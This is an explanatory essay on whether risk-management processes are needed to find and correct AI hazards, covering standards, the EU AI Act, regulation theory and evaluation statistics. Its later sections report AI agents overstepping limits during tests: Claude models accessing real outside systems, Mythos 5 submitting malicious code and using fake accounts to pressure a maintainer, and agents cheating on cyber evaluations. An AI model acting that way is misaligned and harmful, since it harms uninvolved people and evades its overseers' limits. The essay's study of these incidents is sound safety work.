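# Is a risk-management process necessary for finding and correcting AI hazards?

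## What is a risk-management process, and what does following one show?

Risk management is the organised work of identifying what could go wrong with a product or activity, estimating how likely and how bad each outcome would be, and reducing the risks that are too high. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have done this for decades under shared standards. Standards bodies and legislators have recently extended it to artificial intelligence. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have also used parts of it in their own safety policies.

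A risk-management process is a repeated cycle in which an organisation sets scope and criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, with records and review throughout. People disagree about how much this cycle achieves for AI. Critics of process standards point out that a developer can carry out every documented step and still release a dangerous model. Defenders agree but reply that without the steps nobody would find the danger, answer for the release or learn from the failure.

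### The cycle, followed through one hazard

The usual template is ISO 31000, a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for organisations of any size and in any sector. An ISO committee is reviewing a draft that will replace the 2018 text. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adapts the ISO 31000 process into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

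In a hypothetical case, a firm builds an office agent, a language model that can read files, send email and operate other software. Customers use it to file expenses and book travel. A hazard is a possible source of harm. Here, the hazard is that when the agent is denied access to a system, it may find a colleague's password in a shared folder and use it to log in.

In the planning stage, the firm writes down what the agent is for, which systems it can reach, who could be harmed by a mistake and how much risk is acceptable. Some industries set numerical limits on acceptable risk. In US aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In this example, the firm chooses a much looser limit of at most 1 unauthorised login per 100,000 tasks.

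Staff then identify what could lead to such a login. In an old technique called the hazard and operability study, they go through the system part by part with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". For example, they ask what happens if the agent has no permission, or more access than the design assumes. Their list should include both the model's tendency to work around obstacles and the passwords in the shared folder. They are more likely to miss the folder. Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and tends to do, and cover the setting in which it runs less systematically. Staff record each finding in a risk register, which should also include the assumptions behind the entry, the method that produced it and a history of changes.

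Analysis turns the entry into an estimate of likelihood and severity. The firm sets up a mock office, plants passwords within the agent's reach and runs 10,000 tasks in which a system refuses the agent access. The agent uses a planted password in 12 of them. If a refusal and a password within reach occur together in 5% of real tasks, the expected rate is 0.0012 × 0.05, or 6 unauthorised logins per 100,000 tasks. At 50,000 tasks a day across all customers, that is three a day. Severity depends on whether the password opens, say, a room calendar or the payroll. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the grid commonly used to combine the two estimates. It is typically three by three or five by five, with severity along one side and likelihood along the other, and each cell corresponds to a level of risk.

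Evaluation compares the estimated risk with the criterion. The estimate of six per 100,000 exceeds the limit of one, so the firm has to reduce the risk before release. Safety engineers prefer measures that remove a hazard by design, then guards against it, and only then instructions to the user, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For the agent, these could be an account that cannot open the shared folder, a monitor that blocks logins under anyone else's name, and a warning in the manual. If the new account alone cuts the share of tasks with a refusal and a password within reach from 5% to 0.5%, the estimate falls to 0.6 per 100,000, which meets the criterion.

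The agent passes only narrowly, though. Twelve events in 10,000 trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 6 and 21 in 10,000, and the upper rate would put the agent just over the limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to allow for this kind of uncertainty, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, companies' frameworks often have none. Even at 0.6, the firm should expect about two unauthorised logins a week, which is "acceptable" only in the sense that it falls below a limit somebody chose.

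Recording, monitoring and consultation continue throughout all five stages. If a customer later connects the agent to a password manager, the 0.5% estimate no longer holds, and someone has to notice the change, reopen the entry and estimate again.

Four practices within or around this cycle matter most to the argument about AI. A documented evaluation is a test that the developer records in enough detail for others to check, including the model version, conditions, method, result and limits. The mock-office trial qualifies if a second team could rerun it from those records. Change control requires someone to record, assess, test and approve a change to a system before release, and to keep a way to undo it. Incident reporting means recording, escalating and sharing harmful or unexpected events, including near misses such as a login that the monitor stopped. Traceability is the ability to follow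 records from a behaviour back to the model version, training, test and decision behind it.

The general standards do not cover all four equally. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these standards with the safety frameworks of five AI developers. It found that ISO 31000 and related standards do not explicitly address incident reporting, while some of the companies' documents do, including Microsoft's and Anthropic's.

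### Standards for organisations and standards for products

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO describes as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI work. Risk management is only one part of such a system.

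ISO/IEC 23894 is narrower, applying the guidance of ISO 31000 to AI. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers similar material under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that uses either document has to record the consequences of its risks and decide what level of risk it will accept, but Pouget and Zuhdi found no meaningful guidance in them on how to do so.

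Product-safety standards start from the product being sold. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is guidance for standards writers on how to address safety, and ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices. Guide 51 defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, whereas ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including opportunities. A firm whose objectives would hardly suffer if its product injured a stranger could therefore rank the same hazard high under Guide 51's definition and low under ISO 31000's.

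ISO 31000 is guidance and, according to ISO, cannot be used for certification, but organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. According to the certification body DQS, an accredited auditor assesses the organisation's management system in two stages, issues the certificate if the system conforms to the standard, and returns for periodic surveillance audits. The certificate therefore shows that the organisation had a conforming management system when the auditors looked, but not that they tested any model, that the organisation's risk criteria were strict, or that its products rarely misbehave.

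### Why conformity does not entail safety

Process conformity means that an organisation has carried out the activities and kept the records that a standard, a law or a company policy requires. Even full conformity does not logically guarantee that a model or system has a given safety property, such as rarely taking unauthorised actions.

Two hypothetical firms, Alder and Birch, each hold a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 and sell an office agent. Both have an AI policy, a named executive in charge of risk, a risk register and a yearly review. Alder, the firm from the example above, set its limit at 1 unauthorised login per 100,000 tasks, tested its agent in a mock office, and sells an agent with a true rate of 0.6. Birch set its limit at 100 because it judged that customers could reverse most of the damage. Birch tested its model by asking it 500 written questions about whether it would ever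 use a colleague's password. The model answered no every time, Birch filed the results, and management approved the release. In use, Birch's agent makes 40 unauthorised logins per 100,000 tasks, which is about 67 times Alder's rate but within Birch's own limit.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains no test that an agent has to pass. A demanding auditor might well object that a questionnaire is a poor way to learn what an agent does, and certification would then have been worthwhile, but the objection would come from the auditor's own knowledge of AI agents.

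The certificate could still be useful evidence, because firms that keep registers may on average build safer systems than firms that keep none. Finding out whether they do would require data on firms as well as the wording of a standard.

Conformity to a standard can also be much stronger evidence of safety than it is here. Pouget and Zuhdi cite the European Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV, which sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, what they must measure and the thresholds for acceptance. Conforming to it therefore shows something about the product itself. AI standards contain few such requirements, which Pouget and Zuhdi attribute to the technology. Engineers can break conventional software into simple components, check each one and then check the combination. They can't do this with most machine-learning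 systems, so they learn how those systems behave mainly through testing, and the results may not predict behaviour in new situations. Many standards writers have therefore concentrated on governance, transparency and human control, and stayed vague about technical specifications. Lawmakers can make a similar choice through management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan and run their own risk management without prescribing designs or results.

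### Standards from before frontier AI

Relying heavily on conformity has another problem. Ziosi and colleagues find that standards bodies developed most AI-specific risk standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, for narrow AI, meaning systems with a limited range of tasks. Planning under such a standard begins with the system's intended use, but a general-purpose model has many possible uses. The standards also assign separate roles to producers and users of AI, and these roles become harder to separate when a customer retrains a model for a new purpose. Past accidents also provide limited guidance, because public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports and may reflect publicity better than frequency or severity.

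The paper sorts the resulting open problems into three kinds. Some exist because researchers lack scientific or technical consensus, for example on how to keep capability tests valid and reproducible as models improve. Others arise where frontier practice conflicts with established risk management. Developers mostly state their criteria as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. Safety standards instead call for criteria based on the likelihood and severity of harm, which a model's abilities alone do not determine. The remaining problems arise where organisations do not fully implement an accepted approach. Most, for instance, do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

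More diligence in following a process would help with poor implementation, but it will not supply missing science, because a firm can document an unreliable test perfectly. Where the conflict is with risk management itself, the cycle may need revision, so an argument that frontier developers need a process is not necessarily an argument for ISO 31000 in its current form. Ziosi and colleagues also leave general recording, reporting and review out of their survey to keep it manageable, so it covers the four practices only in part.

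### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires a version of the cycle for high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or software that assesses job applicants. General-purpose models fall under a separate chapter. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to run a documented risk management system as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the product's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, take account of data gathered after release, and adopt measures in response. As in engineering, design measures come first, then controls, then information and training.

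Parts of the article concern results as well as activities. The provider must ensure that the remaining risk, for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable", and must test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. But the article contains no figures. On Pouget and Zuhdi's reading of the Act, the provider is responsible for judging the level of risk and choosing suitable measures. If Alder's and Birch's agents counted as high-risk, both firms' limits could appear in an Article 9 file until a standard or an authority set the number.

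These requirements do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk rules from their general start date of 2 August 2026. Article 9 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider that relies on this exemption will need to know exactly what it has changed and when.

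One reason the legislators gave for the delay was that the standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which the EU has formally adopted for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard, on the provider's quality management system, in October 2026. The others for high-risk systems are still in development, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

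## What does it mean to say that process is necessary but not sufficient?

Defenders of process can accept that a firm like Birch may hold a valid certificate and still sell an agent that misuses passwords. They argue that the firm would be even less likely to find the problem without any process. Scholars of regulation have developed this view the furthest, first for food plants and chemical factories and then for AI.

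### From meat plants to language models

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three points at which a government can intervene in a firm's work. The government can tell the firm which technology to use, set a limit on results, such as the amount of a pollutant, or make the firm plan its own controls and usually keep records. Coglianese and Lazer named the third approach management-based regulation.

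A limit on results works well when the government can measure the results cheaply, and a required technology works well when firms are similar and change slowly. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds, as in meat processing. US inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. Plants also differ too much for one set of equipment rules. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring each plant to chart its production line, find the points where it could control contamination, set a limit at each point and keep records.

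Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, place AI in the same category. Models differ in purpose, architecture and training data, developers keep changing them, and customers use a single general-purpose model for many tasks. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it targets. If a regulator bans race as an input, a model may still learn to discriminate by zip code, and the ban may even keep the developer from checking for this. They therefore prefer a "leash", which requires the firm to keep watching its systems, over a "guardrail", which sets a fixed rule about design or results.

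They still see a place for specific rules. An AI-assisted brake should pass the same test as any other brake, and a regulation might require a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves. But they write that a management-based leash "will always be needed" for the remaining, changing risks.

"Always" goes further than the 2003 article, which tied the case for planning rules to the cost of measuring results and the variety of firms. Either condition could change. If researchers developed cheap and trustworthy tests for the harms that matter most, part of AI regulation would no longer meet those conditions. Coglianese was also more guarded about environmental policy. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, he and Nash judged the results unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make such strategies the mainstay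 of environmental protection. The two positions are compatible, since a strategy can be indispensable and still produce only a small part of the results needed.

A 2025 proposal from the Carnegie Endowment would target a frontier AI law at large developers rather than at particular models or uses. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, from a 2018 study of high-hazard industries in the United States and elsewhere, finds that rules requiring management systems may be desirable when risks arise from the details of individual operations and the regulator may not know what those risks are. Regulators tend to combine such rules with specific ones.

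### The argument in steps

Coglianese and Crum write about what the law should require. Extended to the question of how anyone finds and corrects AI hazards, their case can be set out like this:

1. AI systems can do serious harm, and a developer's private interests do not give it enough reason to search for all the ways they might.
2. The systems vary so much, and change so fast, that no regulator can list in advance every design to forbid or every result to measure.
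3. The firms that build and run the systems know more about them than regulators do, or can find out more cheaply.
4. Many hazards will therefore stay hidden unless the firms look for them, and go on looking as systems and uses change.
5. A firm goes on looking only if it gives people the job, records what they find and follows it up. In other words, it needs a risk-management process, and many firms will run a serious one only if somebody makes them.
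6. A firm can carry out every step of a process without trying to find anything, so somebody outside has to check.

Finding and correcting AI hazards requires a risk-management process, but having one does not guarantee that anyone will find or correct them.

The argument claims both that a process is necessary and that a law requiring it is necessary. The first claim could be true without the second, because some firms would run a process anyway. Coglianese and Lazer allow for this, citing European firms that voluntarily adopt environmental management programmes, partly because pollution can be a sign of waste.

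The premise that firms know more than governments is weaker for AI than for food. Coglianese and Lazer assumed for the sake of analysis that firms can generally work out more cheaply than governments how to reach a social goal. That is plausible for a juice factory, whose staff know their own machines. An AI developer has the model, training data and logs, but may know little about the hospital or school where a customer installs the product. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop models, and that even well-run model evaluations are not enough by themselves.

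One of Coglianese and Crum's own cases supports this objection. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but could not classify her. The human driver, whose job was to take over, was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or outside auditor reviewing the company's plan might have proposed more night-time testing. Their suggestion is a guess, and the useful idea in it comes from outside the firm.

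### Why a firm might prefer not to look

Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" of producing analyses and plans. They conclude that regulators or other third parties will have to audit the firms, and that the firms will have to give auditors information about how they trained and operate their systems.

The 2003 article explains why even a rational, law-abiding firm might do this. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that studying its operations will reveal a change that saves it $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the study is worth doing if it costs less than that. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal an improvement that benefits only the public, which the regulator will then force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million. That adds an expected cost of $200,000, so the firm should expect to lose $100,000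 even before paying for the study, and it does better not to do the study.

A rule that firms must fix whatever they find can therefore reduce how much they find. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common situation, firms lack sufficient reason to plan or to carry out their plans, so the government has to enforce both. Even then, firms may treat planning as "a paper exercise". The government relies on insiders because some hazards are visible only to them, but those are also the hazards they can most easily leave out of the file.

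An AI developer that expects a bad test result to delay a launch has the same incentive. Birch's 500 written questions cost little and were unlikely to reveal an expensive problem.

Auditors can counter this only if they can tell a serious search from a perfunctory one. Regulators may lack the expertise to review each firm's plans, according to the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, another chapter of the 2018 study. For frontier AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February) found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks were still limited, partly because little information was public and no standardised external audits existed.

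A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes what safety engineers call "paper safety", which happens when people treat a safety case as a bureaucratic exercise and it merely confirms what they had already decided. To avoid this, the paper recommends collating evidence about risks throughout development.

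### Four meanings of "necessary"

If a hazard goes undetected despite a careful process, that shows process is not sufficient, but it does not refute the claim that process is necessary. Refuting necessity requires a case where someone succeeds without a process, and what counts as success depends on which of four claims the defender is making.

| Claim | Without a process... | What would refute it |
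|---|---|---|
| Strict | nobody ever finds a hazard | One hazard that somebody found by luck or curiosity |
| Reliability | nobody finds hazards reliably | People with no process who find as large a share of hazards as people with a good one |
| Timing | nobody finds a hazard before it does harm | One hazard that somebody found without a process before it hurt anyone |
| Proof | nobody can show that a hazard was found and fixed | A convincing demonstration of a fix by people who kept no records |

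The strict claim is almost certainly false. It implies the other three, so it is the easiest to refute. Coglianese and Crum, citing a December 2022 article in The Intercept, mention that early versions of ChatGPT apparently associated terrorism with Muslims and with people from countries such as Syria and Yemen. Anyone with an account could have come across such answers without a risk register or a test plan.

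The reliability claim is much harder to test, because nobody knows how many hazards a released model has. The 50 hazards that users happened to find could be most of them or a small fraction. An experimenter could plant known faults in a system and see whether a team with a process finds more of them than an equally skilled team that improvises. Counting incidents at firms with and without processes is less informative, because a firm that keeps good records will record more incidents.

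Taken literally, the timing claim would be refuted by a single fault that engineers noticed by chance before it hurt anyone, and this must sometimes happen. Defenders more plausibly mean that such discoveries are rare. They have a decent reason to think so, because outsiders usually cannot use a model until the developer releases it or invites them to test it. Before then, if the developer isn't looking for hazards, probably nobody is. To find evidence against this milder claim, researchers would have to compare when people found hazards with when the harm occurred, across many cases.

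The proof claim is about what others can know, and it could be true even if firms fixed most hazards informally. Alder's new account cut its agent's rate of unauthorised logins from 6 to 0.6 per 100,000 tasks. A customer who runs 1,000 tasks in a month would have expected only 0.06 such logins at the old rate, and so had about a 94% chance of seeing none even if Alder had changed nothing. Seeing none is therefore almost no evidence of a fix. To show that the fix worked, someone has to test the old and new versions under the same conditions and record the results.

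An outside laboratory with access to both versions could run the comparison even if Alder had no records. But the laboratory would have to keep its own records, so whether this counts as success without a process depends on the definition of "process".

### Thin and thick process

In a thin sense, a process is any systematic way of looking for hazards and recording the results. The laboratory has one, and so does a hobbyist who tries 200 prompts on every new model and keeps the answers in a spreadsheet. In this sense, the reliability and proof claims are nearly true by definition, since people who find hazards reliably must be working methodically, and people who can demonstrate a fix must have kept some record of it. The strict claim is still false, because someone can find a hazard by luck.

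However, a claim that is nearly true by definition offers little guidance. Birch also looked for hazards and recorded what it found, so requiring a process in the thin sense gives it no reason to replace its questionnaire with a mock office.

In a thick sense, having a process means conforming to a named standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, or to a specific law, such as Article 9 of the AI Act. The claim that hazards stay hidden without conformity to ISO/IEC 42001 is empirical and could be false. A developer that ignored the standard and found as many hazards as its certified competitors would refute the claim that conformity is necessary for finding hazards reliably.

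Such developers may well exist, since Ziosi and colleagues found a mismatch between frontier practice and the established standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the same mismatch in developers' safety frameworks, yet calls them the most detailed form of voluntary organisational risk management in use. If a developer finds a hazard by following such a framework without conforming to ISO/IEC 42001, that counts against the claim that this standard is necessary, but not against the claim that some process is necessary, because the framework is also a process.

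An argument can easily shift from one sense to the other. For example, someone might argue that people find hazards only if they look for them, which is close to a truism, and conclude that developers should get certified, which needs evidence about what certification does. Coglianese and Crum mostly avoid this shift because they leave the required measures open and want them to vary with the risk. Still, the practices they propose, including impact assessments, adversarial testing and a repeated cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, go well beyond the thin sense.

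Documented evaluation, change control, incident reporting and traceability fall somewhere in between. A firm can have all four without a certificate. They are also specific enough that evidence could show they are unnecessary. Change control, for example, would be unnecessary if firms that released changes without recording or approving them were as good at tracing and reversing failures as firms that recorded and approved theirs.

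### From finding a hazard to fixing it

Hazards have to be corrected as well as found, and a lot can go wrong in between. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) divides the handling of near misses into seven stages, based on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) lists similar tasks for any programme that aims to learn from warning signs, including detecting and filtering the signs, working out their causes and making corrections.

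Finding and correcting a hazard can be divided into four steps. A hazard is surfaced when a test, log or complaint contains evidence of it, and recognised when someone understands what the evidence means. It is escalated when it reaches a person with the authority to change the system, and acted on when that person gets an effective fix made. In Alder's case, the mock office surfaced the hazard by producing logs with 12 unauthorised logins, but an analyst still had to recognise that they were more than a quirk of the test.

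Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm surfaces 80% of its hazards, recognises 90% of those, escalates only 50% of the ones it recognises and acts on 90% of the ones it escalates.

| Situation | Calculation | Share of hazards corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Perfect surfacing | 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Better escalation | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.58 |
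| Starting point plus an outside route that succeeds with probability 0.2 | 1 − (0.676 × 0.8) | 0.46 |

The firm corrects about a third of its hazards although three of its four steps work well. Even perfect testing would raise the share only to 0.41, because staff would still escalate only half of the hazards they recognise. Raising the escalation rate from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the share far more. Real organisations seem to have this problem too. According to the National Academy of Engineering, investigators commonly find missed signals and dismissed alerts after catastrophes, and near misses preceded both the Concorde crash and the Paddington rail crash in London. The academy also warns that signals look more obvious after an accident than before it.

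The outside route stands for journalists, researchers, customers and anyone else who can get a hazard corrected without the firm's internal process. The internal process misses 67.6% of hazards and outsiders miss 80%. If the two are independent, both miss about 54%, and the other 46% or so get corrected. Without the internal process, outsiders would still get 20% corrected, so on these numbers the process is not strictly necessary, though it accounts for more than half of the corrections.

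These results depend on assumptions about independence. Multiplying the four figures for the internal process is valid here because each figure describes only the hazards that passed the previous step. If a firm measured each step on different hazards, it could multiply the figures only by assuming that success at one step does not depend on success at another.

Changing one figure in the table also assumes that the others stay the same, which they may not. The National Academy of Engineering notes that a low threshold for reporting can overwhelm a system with false alarms. If the firm surfaced every hazard but the volume of reports cut recognition from 0.9 to 0.7, the share corrected would be 1.0 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.315, slightly lower than at the start.

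An average can also hide which hazards go uncorrected. *Prevent or Report?* explains why near misses may go unreported when a company relies on reports from a contractor who is also responsible for preventing them. The team that trained a model might be in the same position at an AI firm. Suppose half the hazards are cheap to fix and half are expensive, and staff escalate 90% of the cheap ones and 10% of the expensive ones. The average escalation rate is still 0.5 and the overall correction rate is still 0.32, but the firm corrects 58% of the cheap hazards and only 6% of the expensive ones.

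The figure of 0.46 is the least certain, because outsiders and insiders may miss the same hazards. Both may use the same popular tests, or overlook hazards that appear only after weeks of use. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the general point that extra layers of protection add nothing if all of them fail under the same conditions. The total would stay at 0.32 if outsiders got only those hazards corrected that the firm would have corrected anyway, and would rise to 0.52 if the two groups never overlapped. A firm could check the overlap by counting the hazards that both routes reach. If the two routes were independent, this would be about 6% of all hazards, and a much higher figure would mean that outsiders add less than the table suggests.

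Outsiders may also depend on the firm to correct the hazards they find. A reporter can report a hazard but can't retrain the model. If managers ignore both internal warnings and newspaper articles, both routes fail, however many people are looking from outside. The outside route is fully independent only when someone else can make the correction, such as a customer who can cut off the agent's access or a regulator who can order the agent off the market.

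## Do documented evaluations reveal dangerous capabilities?

Before a model is released, its developer and invited testers look for hazards mainly through evaluations. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, while alignment evaluations measure whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, considers alignment evaluation the much harder scientific problem.

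### How a test becomes evidence

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who could do harm and what the AI would contribute. For example, a chatbot might guide a novice through the laboratory work needed to produce a virus. Models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but these tests don't measure practical skills such as keeping cells alive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

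Testers then need a task that can stand in for the threat. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a novice could do everything alone.

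The model version, the tools and the effort allowed can each change the result, so testers have to fix and record them. In this trial, 77 people had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models, then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and unlimited attempts. The AI group also got access to GPT-5 after OpenAI released it about two weeks before the end, so the trial does not measure the effect of any single model.

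Scoring should not depend on what the scorer hopes to find. The assessors received samples from both groups mixed together and did not know which participants had used AI. When testing an AI agent, scorers often need to read the transcript (the log of what the agent did), because an agent can reach the right answer by cheating. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

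The testers then compare the score with a threshold they set in advance. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on other measures, with higher success rates in four of the five tasks and more people completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the data could have reported either an alarming or a reassuring result. But the trial set no level of extra help at which a developer would have to act, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what that level would be.

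Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, because success rates were much lower than the roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it that they had planned for. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect for these novices and these models, but it is not evidence that chatbots make no difference, and they also warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

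### What the record adds

Someone who read only that AI made "no significant difference" would not know that the trial had limited ability to detect one. A full record lets other people challenge both the conclusion and how the test was run. Hong and colleagues, for instance, lowered the pass mark for one task after the study ended but before they knew who had used AI. They reported the change, so readers can decide whether it matters.

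A second team can also use the record to repeat the test, or to compare successive versions of a model under the same conditions. Those conditions include the computing budget, since UK AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, and even how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. Developers publish some of this information in system cards, documents that accompany new models, but Ziosi and colleagues describe the adoption of system cards as uneven.

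Evaluators can also search old transcripts for behaviour they weren't looking for during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The search missed some relevant transcripts. In August 2026, Anthropic's staff found a fourth case, from January, while assembling records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

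The January evaluation had produced evidence of the hazard, but nobody at Anthropic recognised it for about seven months. If the company had kept only the scores, its staff would have had nothing to search. This is good evidence that records help people find hazards, though it also shows that a firm can hold the evidence for a long time without knowing it.

### What zero failures can show

Many evaluations find no failures, and people easily read too much into this. Suppose a firm runs 300 independent trials of an agent and sees no misbehaviour. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make it even less likely, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

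At a failure rate of 1%, ten million uses would produce 100,000 failures. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the firm can't rule out 100,000 from this test.

If n trials are all clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the firm would need about three million clean trials, which is rarely practical. It needs fewer if it concentrates on the dangerous situation. For Alder's office agent, that is a refusal with a password within reach, which happens in 0.5% of tasks after the firm's fix. To meet Alder's limit of 1 unauthorised login per 100,000 tasks, the agent may fail in at most 0.2% of those situations, because 0.002 × 0.005 = 0.00001. Alder could show this with about 1,500 clean trials of that situation, compared with about 300,000 trials of ordinary tasks. The smaller number depends on the 0.5% estimate being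 right.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 trials are really 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the agent always behaves the same way in the same scenario. The firm then has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to almost 10%.

Even with independent trials, the limit applies only to uses that resemble the test. Suppose a tenth of real tasks last for weeks and the firm tested only short ones. If the agent never fails on short tasks but fails on 20% of long ones, it fails 2% of the time overall, or 200,000 times in ten million uses. That is twice the supposed maximum, even though the firm's arithmetic and records are correct. Because the test provides no information about long tasks, the firm can conclude only that the total is below about 1.1 million, which allows for failures on up to 1% of the nine million short tasks and on all one million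 long ones.

Real null results have the same weaknesses. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reports no confirmed instance of any of four frontier models sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. But two of the models often refused to engage with the research, and a refusal reveals little about what a model would do in work it accepts. In another set of tests, UK AISI placed models as research agents inside AI companies in 297 scenarios. It urged caution about the results, partly because the scenarios covered a limited range of misbehaviour. The number of scenarios is also close to the 300 trials above, and a research team wrote them, so they are not a random sample of what agents will meet in use.

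### The July 2026 test of Mythos 5

Evaluations can also cause harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. The researchers ran seven models 122 times in total. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, the researchers gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

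In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

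The evaluation revealed a hazard more severe than UK AISI had anticipated, but its safety precautions were inadequate. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the researchers learned of it on 28 July from a general security alert, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. They stopped all the runs within an hour of learning of it. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means.

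UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Under the risk-management cycle, someone should have reassessed the risk when the models changed. The set-up was also at fault in Anthropic's four cases, where the evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In the same month as UK AISI's incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation.

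Evaluators therefore need a risk-management process for their own tests. UK AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access, and is adding real-time monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states the underlying rule that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, UK AISI also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

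### Replaying the incident

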